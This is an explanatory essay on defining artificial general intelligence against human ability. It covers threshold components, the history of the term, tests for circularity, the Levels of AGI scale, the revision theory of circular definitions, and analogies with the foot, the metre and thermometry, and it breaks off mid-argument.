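# Defining AGI by Human Ability Without Circularity

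## The problem with defining AGI by human ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle the broad range of intellectual work people handle, as opposed to one that only plays chess or filters spam. Most definitions refer to human beings, and the most common is that an AGI is an AI that can do what humans can do. This definition sets a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a system gets a label or triggers a rule.

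Two people can apply the formula to the same system and disagree about the result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

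Both men could be right about Astra. A system that outperforms office workers at most computer tasks may still fail at something a child finds easy, and whether that failure counts depends on whether "what humans can do" means most of it or all of it. Further tests of the model would not settle which meaning to use. Brockman had not named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Neither had Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had announced that "AGI has arrived".

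### The five blanks

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, had questions about another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". "Which humans? Smarter at what?" she asked Information Age, and then went on to environments, conditions and tools. A threshold that anyone can check has to answer questions of this kind. Its full form is:

> System S qualifies if, under conditions C, it reaches level q of population H on a share r of tasks T.

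S is the system under test. The other five letters are blanks for the author of the threshold to fill. As arithmetic, let s(t) be the system's score on task t and h(t) the score at level q of population H on the same task, both under conditions C. The system qualifies when

> (number of tasks in T with s(t) ≥ h(t)) ÷ (number of tasks in T) ≥ r

T is the list of tasks. A task battery is a list of tasks with scoring rules, given to both people and AI systems. Most AI scores in the news come from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems with one another, and many benchmarks have no human results.

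Conditions, the C in the formula, are the time, instructions, tools and any outside help allowed to the people and the machine. They can greatly affect scores. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

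H is the reference population, the group of people whose performance sets the human level. A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular sample of people on the tasks given to the AI system. The sample often consists of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises this habit. It also discusses GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70% and the leading models in the paper's comparison score 85–88%. This result compares the models only with specialists. Adults in general would presumably score far lower, which would put the models much further ahead of them.

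The level q sets how high within the population a system must reach, and authors usually give it as a percentile. A score at the 90th percentile equals or beats the scores of 90% of the group. Percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning they report a position within a group of people. A criterion-referenced score reports what the test-taker did, regardless of what share of people could do it. Romero and colleagues give the example of counting how many two-digit numbers someone can remember. Anchored scales are rating scales whose levels correspond to fixed descriptions or fixed shares of a population, so that "level 3" means the same thing from one test to the next.

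The last blank, r, is the share of tasks on which the system has to reach that level. The share matters because AI systems tend to be uneven, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores suggest such unevenness but don't prove it, because neither shows how people would do. Setting a share is one kind of decision rule, which turns many scores into one verdict. Other rules take an average or require a minimum on every ability.

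Whether a system qualifies can depend on how the blanks are filled, as an invented example shows. Suppose a battery has 100 office tasks, the conditions are fixed, q is the 50th percentile and r is "more than half". A system beats the median adult on 80 tasks and the median professional on 45. It qualifies if the reference population is all adults, but not if it is professionals. If r is raised to 90%, the system fails against both groups with the same scores.

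Real definitions diverge in much the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The exercise is useful for showing how much the answer varies with the definition. It can't be used to judge how good systems are now, because one person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

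*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no fixed reference point and so cannot define AGI. People differ by education, culture and access to tools, and there is no canonical set of tasks and no agreed way to add abilities together. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but a definition could still specify which people, tools and tasks to use and how to add the abilities together. Romero and colleagues note that the metre also began as a convention.

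### How the blanks stayed open

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about arms races. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Its examples included running a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Gubrud worried that such machines would replace people in war and production, so he had little need to specify how good a pilot the machine had to be. He did recognize that the conditions under which humans and machines work affect the comparison. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire or take breaks and would have direct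 access to databases.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that he suggested it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition they quote from that book describes systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied complex problems, and learn to solve new ones. It does not mention humans. The human comparison came when Legg and Goertzel popularized the description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

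By 2023 Legg had tightened his definition to require "better than typical human performance" on nearly every kind of mental work that people can ordinarily do. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who quotes it in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, took "typical" to mean the average untrained person and objected that this lowered the standard. Nobody, he argued, would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* takes the opposite position, that almost no human could meet many supposedly human-level standards. Legg has since distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which is also capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane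 Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, so the choice of level shifts his forecast by several years.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and each could give a different answer. The focus on economic work also treats other kinds of work as less valuable, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence*. The charter's wording is part of a longer shift in the field. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how definitions moved from any task a human could do, including fixing a car, to tasks at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those.

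*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions and found that many, including Legg's, left two questions ambiguous: "what tasks?" and "which people?" Legg co-wrote the paper with other DeepMind researchers. Four of the wordings fill the five blanks as follows.

| Wording | Tasks (T) | Conditions (C) | Level (q) | Population (H) | Share (r) |
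|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | industrial and military operations that need a human mind | open | "usable" | open | "essentially any" |
| Legg's early wording, in Morris and colleagues | cognitive tasks people can typically do | open | open | "people" | open |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | economically valuable work | "highly autonomous", otherwise open | "outperform" | "humans" | "most" |
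| Legg in 2023, in Marcus | cognitive tasks humans can typically do | open | above "typical" | "humans" | "virtually all" |

The conditions column is the emptiest, and no entry under population is specific enough for a tester to know whom to recruit. Later proposals are more specific about the population. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a system with a well-educated individual, and Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues set their levels by percentiles of skilled adults but left open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools.

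### Four faults

An empty blank is only one of the ways in which a definition can fail, and the faults call for different repairs.

A definition is circular if people can apply it only when they already know what the defined term covers. For example, "an AGI is a system that can do every task that requires general intelligence" is circular because a tester would need to know what general intelligence is, which the definition is supposed to explain, before listing the tasks. Critics have long made a similar objection to human intelligence tests, arguing that researchers can validate them only against other intelligence tests.

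A threshold is tautological if its wording alone determines whether a system meets it, regardless of test results. An example is "AI reaches human level when it can do the things only humans can do." Once a machine can do something, it is no longer something only humans can do, so no machine can ever meet the threshold.

An underspecified definition omits details needed to apply it, so different readers reach different verdicts on the same system. "Matches humans at most cognitive tasks" is underspecified but not circular. A reader who supplies the missing details, such as which tasks and which people, can test a system against it.

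A definition is vague when it has borderline cases, and it can have them even after every blank is filled in. An example is "beats the median adult, without tools and within an hour each, on nearly all of these 100 tasks". Everyone will agree that 99 tasks are enough and that 60 are too few, but they may disagree about 91. Replacing "nearly all" with a number resolves this.

A tester needs an operational definition, which states the procedure for finding out whether the term applies. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson came fairly close in 2005 with his "employment test", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. It measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This gives the tester something to count, but someone still has to list the jobs and define "acceptably".

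### What depends on the wording

Whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce that it has arrived, and Aguilera Briones points out that such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects definitions ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, so two people who predict different dates for AGI may only be using different definitions. Some AI companies' safety policies also require extra precautions when a system reaches a stated capability threshold.

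OpenAI's charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, the company will stop competing with it and start assisting it. When that promise applies depends on what "AGI" means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without defining the term.

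For a time, money also depended on the definition of AGI. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 recounts in *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with a fixed date, 2030.

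## Testing a definition for circularity

An author should check a definition for circularity before filling in its missing details, because a tester can't use a circular definition without already knowing what AGI is. Three tests, run in order, are usually enough, and they require little more than the definition's wording and two patient readers.

### Three tests

The substitution test comes from logic. The author replaces the defined term with its definition wherever the term occurs, repeats this if the term reappears, and then tries to derive a verdict on a particular system from what remains. Logicians call the underlying requirement eliminability. On the traditional account, which Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023), a definition must let a reader turn every sentence containing the defined term into an equivalent sentence without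 it.

Suppose a company defines an AGI as "a system with general intelligence", and general intelligence as "the ability that sets an AGI apart from other software". Substituting the second definition into the first makes an AGI "a system with the ability that sets an AGI apart from other software". The definition still contains the term "AGI", and repeating the substitution doesn't remove it, so nobody could use the definition to work out whether a given chatbot qualifies.

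A term that reappears in its own definition is not always a problem, however. Mathematicians define powers in two lines:

> m⁰ = 1
>
> mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m

The second line defines one power in terms of another. But each substitution lowers the exponent by one, and at zero the first line gives a plain number, so 2³ = 2² × 2 = 2¹ × 2 × 2 = 2⁰ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A definition in AI could have the same structure. For example, "generation 0 is GPT-4, and each later generation is the first system to double the previous generation's score on this battery" defines each later generation by the one before it, but a tester can trace any generation back to GPT-4.

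In the two-assessor test, the author gives the definition and one set of results to two people who work separately and share no prior view of AGI. Colleagues from the same laboratory are a poor choice, since a shared but unwritten idea of AGI may lead them to agree. If the assessors disagree, the author asks each what they had to add to reach a verdict. If they added details such as which adults or how much time, the definition is underspecified, and the author can write those details in. If they can settle the disagreement only by arguing about what counts as general intelligence, the definition is circular, probably because of a word that looked harmless during substitution.

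The systems they assess should include borderline ones, because a high rate of agreement on easy cases proves little. Two assessors who each reject nine systems in ten will agree 82% of the time even by guessing (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Few authors have run this test. Aguilera Briones lists independent application and testing with several raters among the work still to do. *A Definition of AGI* should do comparatively well, since it specifies many narrow tasks and claims that anyone can check by hand whether an AI solves them, a claim that two assessors could test.

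The pass-or-fail test detects tautological thresholds. The author tries to invent two score sheets, one that meets the threshold and one that misses it. If either is impossible, the wording alone determines the result. The test is worth applying to people as well as machines. No human can meet the threshold "outperforms every human", because nobody outperforms themselves. A machine could meet it or miss it, so the threshold is not tautological for machines, but "human level" would be an odd name for it.

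### Where circles enter

The most obvious place to look for circularity is the term being defined. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accuse the field of defining generality in human terms and then using humanity as the model of generality. Magnus Carlsen, they note, is good at chess compared with other people, but ordinary programs beat him easily. They argue that people overlook their own limits because they cannot see the tasks outside their range.

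The accusation of circularity is fair to one argument but not to most definitions. If "general" means "covers what humans cover", then "humans are general" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. But a tester can apply the definition "an AGI covers what humans cover" by listing what people do, without knowing what "general" means. That definition therefore passes the substitution test for circularity, although it leaves many details unspecified. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves call none of the seven AGI definitions they tabulate circular. They call four inconsistent, two infeasible and one impossible to assess.

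Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are general. They compare the brain to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Whichever side is right, Hassabis and Musk avoid circularity, because "can learn anything computable" explains generality without mentioning people and so leaves open whether humans are general. Using people to set the scale is not circular either. Romero and colleagues point out that one can take the average human foot as a unit and still measure feet with it.

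A definition can also be circular because of its task list, as in "every task that requires general intelligence". Psychologists ran into this problem a century ago. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned that an intelligence test is unlike a ruler, which measures length, something people have learned to isolate wherever it occurs, in soldiers or in bricks. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), which reads like a reply to Lippmann but was written before his series appeared.

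Whether the phrase deserves its fame as an example of circularity depends on what "the tests" refers to. If it refers to a fixed list, such as the tests the US Army had recently given its soldiers, the definition passes the substitution test, because an examiner can give those tests and read off the score. The definition becomes circular only if someone proposes a new test and asks whether it is a test of intelligence. To decide that, Boring would give many people both the new test and an established intelligence test, and see how closely the two sets of scores correlated. Like the definition of powers, this approach has a fixed starting point and a rule for extending it.

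Boring knew the definition was narrow. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, and he offered the definition as a starting point until further observation allowed them to extend it. No observation can show such a definition to be wrong. Boring mentioned army surgeons who were plainly competent but scored low. On his definition, they had special abilities other than intelligence, so their scores were not evidence against the tests, as many readers would take them to be. People could still replace the definition if it turned out to be unhelpful.

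A definition of AGI can likewise use a fixed list of tasks, as *A Definition of AGI* does, though someone will dispute the list. If the list is left open, the definition needs a rule for adding tasks. Morris and colleagues favour a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding, and would deny a system a given level if testers found tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Testers can apply that rule by watching people, whereas a rule that admitted "tasks calling for general intelligence" would make the definition circular again.

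The moving bar works differently. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler formulated what others later named the AI effect. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in *CV* he says his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who think of intelligence as uniquely human and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal manages to do must be something else.

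As a threshold for machines, the phrase passes two of the three tests. The word "intelligence" disappears on substitution, and two assessors will always agree, because both will reject every machine. It fails the pass-or-fail test. Like "the things only humans can do", the threshold is tautological, because a task stops counting as soon as a machine does it. Adding a date solves this, because "tasks that no machine could do on 1 January 2026" is a fixed list that a machine could work through. Benchmark designers create a milder form of the problem when they keep only the tasks that people solve and current systems fail. This guarantees a low first score, but later systems can still pass.

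### The skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*

Circularity is hardest to spot when an author compares a system with a reference population chosen for having the skill under test. The best-known framework that might have this problem is *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023 and later revised. It rates a system's performance on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Performance required | Examples on a single task or narrow set of tasks |
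|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early language program |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
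| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones. A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may be stronger on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI and listed no general system at a higher level. Those ratings are now three years old, but the scale is still in use. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI.

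The top level, Superhuman, contains a small tautology. Morris and colleagues note that a system with abilities people lack, such as communicating with animals, would by definition outperform all humans at them. Every person scores zero on such a task, so a machine that succeeds once in a hundred attempts counts as Superhuman. Comparison with people doesn't show how well the machine performs these tasks, so a tester would need a criterion-referenced score.

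The larger worry is the word "skilled". Morris and colleagues explain in a note that above the Emerging level they take percentiles from a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, since including people who know no English would make the standard absurdly low. But skill comes in degrees, so the examiner has to decide how skilled an adult must be to be included in the sample.

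### The median of the skilled

A simple case shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose that adults' scores on some task run evenly from 0 to 100, so that 10% of adults score below 10, 20% below 20 and so on. Call people skilled if they score above a cut-off c. The skilled then fill the range between c and 100 evenly, and their median lies halfway along it:

> median of the skilled = (c + 100) ÷ 2

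A lenient examiner who sets c at 20 gets a Competent threshold of 60, while a strict one who sets c at 80 gets 90. A system that scores 75, and so beats 75% of all adults, is Competent for the first examiner but not for the second.

The cut-off matters less at higher levels. With a cut-off of c, the threshold at level q, written as a fraction, is c + q × (100 − c). The two examiners' thresholds differ by 30 points at Competent, by 6 at Expert (92 and 98), and by 0.6 at Exceptional (99.2 and 99.8). The meaning of "skilled" therefore matters most at Competent, the level closest to what people usually mean by AGI. Real scores are seldom spread so evenly, so the numbers would differ, but raising the cut-off can never lower the median of the people who remain.

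Neither examiner's procedure is circular, even though both selected people by their scores on the same test, because each fixed the cut-off c before calculating the median. The definition becomes circular if someone explains "skilled" as "competent at the task" and then takes "competent" to mean reaching the Competent threshold. The cut-off then has to equal the threshold that is calculated from it.

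One can still try to calculate it. Start by counting everybody as skilled, so that c is 0 and the median is 50. Only people who reach 50 now count as skilled, and their median is 75. Only people who reach 75 count after that, which gives 87.5, and the sequence continues:

> 0, 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75, …

Each round halves the remaining distance to 100. Another round changes nothing only when c = (c + 100) ÷ 2, so the sequence can settle only at c = 100. In a sample of 1,000 people with no tied scores, ten rounds leave one person, the top performer. The sequence also approaches 100 if the examiner uses the 90th or 99th percentile instead of the median. Competent, Expert and Exceptional therefore all end up at 100, and the scale no longer distinguishes between them.

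### When a circular definition still gives an answer

Calculating in rounds like this is the central idea of the revision theory of circular definitions. Gupta and Hans Herzberger arrived at it independently and first published it in 1982 to deal with paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995). Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in a 1993 book. *Truth and Circular Definitions*, by Orilia and Varzi, summarizes the book's basic thesis as the claim that many central concepts are inherently circular and that the standard theory of definitions cannot fully explain them.

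An ordinary definition separates the things that fall under a term from those that don't. On the revision theory, a circular definition instead gives a rule for improving a guess about which things fall under the term. One starts with a guess, applies the definition as if the guess were correct, and repeats the process with the new guess that results. The result depends on how the guesses behave in the long run.

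Gupta and Mackereth illustrate the possibilities with an invented term, G. It applies to Socrates, to Plato if it applies to Plato, to Aristotle if it does not apply to Aristotle, and to nothing else. Whatever the first guess, after one round G applies to Socrates and not to the philosopher Xenocrates, and these verdicts are called categorical because they never change again. The verdict on Plato is also stable, but it depends on the first guess. The verdict on Aristotle switches in every round.

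Definitions of AGI can behave in each of these ways. Suppose a definition says "an AGI is a system that performs at least as well as some AGI". If the assessor first guesses that there are no AGIs, no system ever qualifies. If the assessor first guesses that GPT-6 Astra is one, then Astra and every system at least as good as Astra qualify in every later round. As with Plato, the answer depends on the assessor's first guess. Now change the definition to "an AGI is a system that outperforms every AGI". If there are no AGIs, every system trivially meets this condition, so all systems count as AGIs in the next round. But no system outperforms itself, so none counts as an AGI in the round after that, and the verdict keeps alternating, as with Aristotle.

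Under the circular definition of "skilled", only people who score 100 ultimately qualify. Someone who scores 80 counts as skilled while the cut-off is 0, 50 and 75, but stops qualifying when it reaches 87.5 and never qualifies again. Any starting group with at least one person in it leads to the same result, so the definition does give a definite answer. But an author who wrote "50th percentile" presumably didn't mean that only the best person alive is skilled.

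Other circular definitions lead to a useful result. The forum post *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* gives the example of clustering, in which a computer assigns each data point to the group whose features fit it best and calculates those features from the points in the group. The skilled can be defined the same way, as the people whose scores are closer to the average score of the skilled than to that of the unskilled. On the even spread, a first cut-off of 20 gives averages of 10 and 60, and their midpoint, 35, becomes the next cut-off. The following cut-offs are 42.5 and 46.25, and they approach 50. Starting from 80, the cut-offs fall to 65, 57.5 and 53.75 and also approach 50. The median score of the skilled would then be 75. With real, uneven scores, clustering can settle on different groups from different starting points, so an author would have to check whether the starting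 point changes the result.

In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta studies the cases in which the process finishes. He calls a definition finite if, whatever the first guess, a limited number of rounds leads to guesses that repeat. In one of his examples, a term applies to object *a* if it applies to *a* or *b*, and to object *b* if it applies to neither. Guessing "neither" gives *b*, then *a*, and *a* from then on. Every other guess leads to *a* at once. By contrast, the definition that produces the sequence 0, 50, 75, 87.5 is not finite when scores can take any value. Every score below 100 drops out in some round, but no single round removes them all.

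Gupta showed that if a finite circular definition gives a definite yes or no for everything, an ordinary definition can classify everything the same way, so nobody drafting a threshold needs to keep the circular one. He also showed that there is no general method for finding out whether a circular definition is finite. An author who suspects that a numerical threshold is circular can instead run the calculation from a low first guess and a high one. If both lead to the same sensible number, the author should replace the circular wording with that number. If they lead to different numbers, or to an absurd one, the definition needs an outside criterion.

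### The reply open to the *Levels* authors

Morris and colleagues already use an outside criterion in their own example, selecting people by literacy and fluency in English before comparing how well they write. An examiner can establish that someone is fluent without knowing how well the median fluent adult writes, so the group can be chosen first and the median calculated once. Burnell and colleagues similarly avoid circularity by selecting adults according to their schooling, which an examiner can check before the test. For professional tasks, a licence or some years of practice could serve the same purpose.

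On this reading, *Levels of AGI* passes the substitution test, since "Competent" can be replaced by a percentile, a group of people and a set of tasks, none of which requires a prior idea of AGI. It also passes the pass-or-fail test at the Competent level. On any one task, about half of the skilled adults reach the median, and a machine could fall on either side of it. One person would find it very hard to reach the median on most tasks, because the comparison group changes from programmers to translators to accountants. This makes the threshold demanding for humans, but it doesn't determine whether a machine would meet it.

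The note about skilled adults works less well when two assessors apply it, because English fluency is an unusually convenient example. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Almost every adult can do both to some extent, and asking for help has no obvious equivalent of "fluent in English". One assessor might include all adults, which puts the Competent threshold at 50 if scores are evenly spread. Another might include only people who are noticeably good at the task and arrive at 90, and both would be following the definition. The note is therefore underspecified rather than circular. Morris and colleagues could fix it by stating, for each task, who counts as having the skill and how an examiner finds out before the test begins.

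## Deciding whether to use humans as the yardstick

Even when a definition isn't circular, its author has to decide whether it should refer to humans at all. Measuring human-like ability against humans sounds like assuming the answer. Romero and colleagues, who rate AI systems on scales based on human scores, admit that their method "may look circular" and respond with an argument about feet.

### The foot argument

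The published version takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it has five steps.

1. People can recognise a human foot without a ruler.
2. They can compare the lengths of two feet without a unit, by putting them side by side.
3. A particular group of feet therefore has a definite average length on a particular day.
4. Anyone may call that length "one foot" and mark it on a rod.
5. The rod then measures anything that has a length, including feet.

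Jacob Köbel, a sixteenth-century German author, gave surveyors almost this method. They were to stop sixteen men, tall and short, as they happened to leave church, line up their left feet heel to toe, and take a sixteenth of the total length as the lawful foot.

Suppose five people's feet are 22, 24, 25, 26 and 28 cm long. Their average, 25 cm, becomes the unit, so the feet measure 0.88, 0.96, 1.00, 1.04 and 1.12 units, and a two-metre door measures 8. The definition guarantees only that this group averages 1 when the unit is set. If their grandchildren's feet average 26 cm, that is 1.04 units, which nobody could have known from the definition.

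The same steps work for ability. A tester draws adults from a population register, gives them a task battery and records the median score as "human level". The group's median is then at human level by stipulation, but the tester still has to find out whether a machine, or any other person, reaches it.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the tester can pick out the people and the tasks without using the concept being defined. Choosing people from a register of adults meets this condition, but choosing "people of normal general intelligence" does not if general intelligence is what is being defined. Romero and colleagues meet it a little awkwardly, because they use language models to estimate how the world's population would score. This doesn't make the definition circular, but the standard could inherit mistakes that those models share with the systems under test.

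The second condition is that the standard stays fixed once it is set. If a surveyor recalculated the foot from the feet of each group he measured, every group would average one foot, and nobody could discover that one group had longer feet than another. An author may replace an old human baseline with a new one, but should then treat the new one as a second standard with its own date.

### What the metre adds

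Whoever sets an AGI threshold could keep a baseline that turns out to miss the true adult median by a point, as long as the error is public. The metre was kept despite a similar error. In the 1790s French scientists set out to make it one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They assumed that the Earth is flattened by one part in 334, when the true figure is closer to one in 298, and their platinum bar came out about a fifth of a millimetre too short. Their successors kept the bar's length because having a shared length mattered more than matching a round fraction of the Earth.

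In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the standard metre bar in Paris is the one thing of which we can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it is not. He was pointing to the bar's role as the standard for measuring other things, which means that calling it a metre long doesn't report a measurement.

Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures. On his account, "one metre" refers to the length the bar had at a certain moment. Whoever fixes the term this way knows without measuring that the bar was one metre long at that moment. Yet the bar could have been a different length if, for example, someone had heated it.

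The adults in a calibration group play the same role as the metre bar. On Wittgenstein's view, it is no discovery that their median is at human level. On Kripke's view, the tester knows this without further testing, although the same adults might have scored higher with better schooling, and "human level" would then have referred to a higher score. The two philosophers differ only over what to say about the standard itself. On either view, it is not trivial to say that a machine reaches the standard, just as it is not trivial to say that a table is a metre long.

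### Thermometers before temperature

People can add lengths by laying feet or metre bars end to end, but they can't add one person's skill to another's in this way. Ability is more like temperature, since pouring two cups of warm water together doesn't make the water twice as hot. The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how people learned to measure temperature before they had a settled definition of it.

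Early thermometry would look familiar to anyone who reads AI benchmarks. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint of 1693 that thermometer makers marked their degrees by "Standards kept by each particular Workman". The makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But it is hard to see how anyone could know this about water without already having a thermometer.

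Chang's solution starts from touch. People can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice. They can then build a thermoscope, a tube without a numbered scale in which liquid rises and falls, and trust it because it mostly agrees with what they feel. Later they can use it to correct their sense of touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives one reading. Investigators could use thermoscopes to check how constant the boiling temperature of water is, and only then number the scale. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast explains it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that position.

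Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that scientists had to make phenomena such as the boiling point stable before they could use them as standards. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring order to thermometry. Human baselines need similar work. If a median score shifts by ten points when the tester rewrites the instructions, it is not yet stable enough to use as a standard.

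Agreement on the fixed points also does not settle what a thermometer should read between them. NYU's notes reproduce Chang's figures for three thermometers, all marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, with evenly spaced degrees in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the same bath, one thermometer reads 50 and another 26. The forum post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* explains that mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions, with 99 parts freezing to 1 part boiling giving one degree, would show which is right only if the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. Nobody could check that without a thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same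 type gave the same readings as each other, and rejecting types that did not.

Anyone setting an AGI threshold can use Regnault's test by building two test batteries by the same rule, setting the human level on each, and checking whether the same systems pass both. If a system passes one and clearly fails the other, the rule has not yet fixed a standard. Disagreement at readings between the fixed points matters less here, because a yes-or-no threshold needs only one point on the scale.

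The comparison with temperature fails at a later stage. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) connected temperature to the theory of heat engines, which gave physicists a reason to prefer some thermometers to others. Nobody has a comparable theory of general ability, so an author can show that a battery of tests is consistent and useful, but not that it is the correct one.

### People vary

The spread in human scores is a problem only for definitions that say "human level" without naming a statistic, because a median or an average is a single number. Even the bar that once defined the metre changed length with temperature, so its keepers had to specify the temperature at which its length counted.

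Variation among people makes the human standard uncertain, but the tester can calculate by how much. If adults' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of a random sample of 100 people has a standard error of 15 ÷ √100 = 1.5 points. With 2,500 people, it falls to 0.3. Either sample is large enough to show that a machine scoring 20 points above the sample average beats the average adult, but the tester would need the larger one to confirm a one-point lead.

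The objection is stronger when there are many tasks. A foot has one length, but a person can be at the median in arithmetic and far below it in writing. "The median human" on 100 tasks is therefore a set of 100 median scores that probably no actual person has. The foot argument justifies each score separately but doesn't show how to combine them, which requires a decision rule.

### Majumdar's relativity result

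In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar dismisses human-level intelligence as a "sociological comparison". He objects that it lacks a reference point and that people are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines, and their successes reflect the surroundings they have adapted to.

He is right about people, but human ability can be limited and still serve as a yardstick, just as the average foot can measure length without being especially long. A threshold can also be sociological without being flawed. Someone who wants to know whether machines can take over a society's office work needs to compare them with that society's office workers.

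Majumdar's own definition judges an agent A relative to a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives each task a weight, a performance measure Π, and a budget B that limits computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The first of his nine conditions is breadth:

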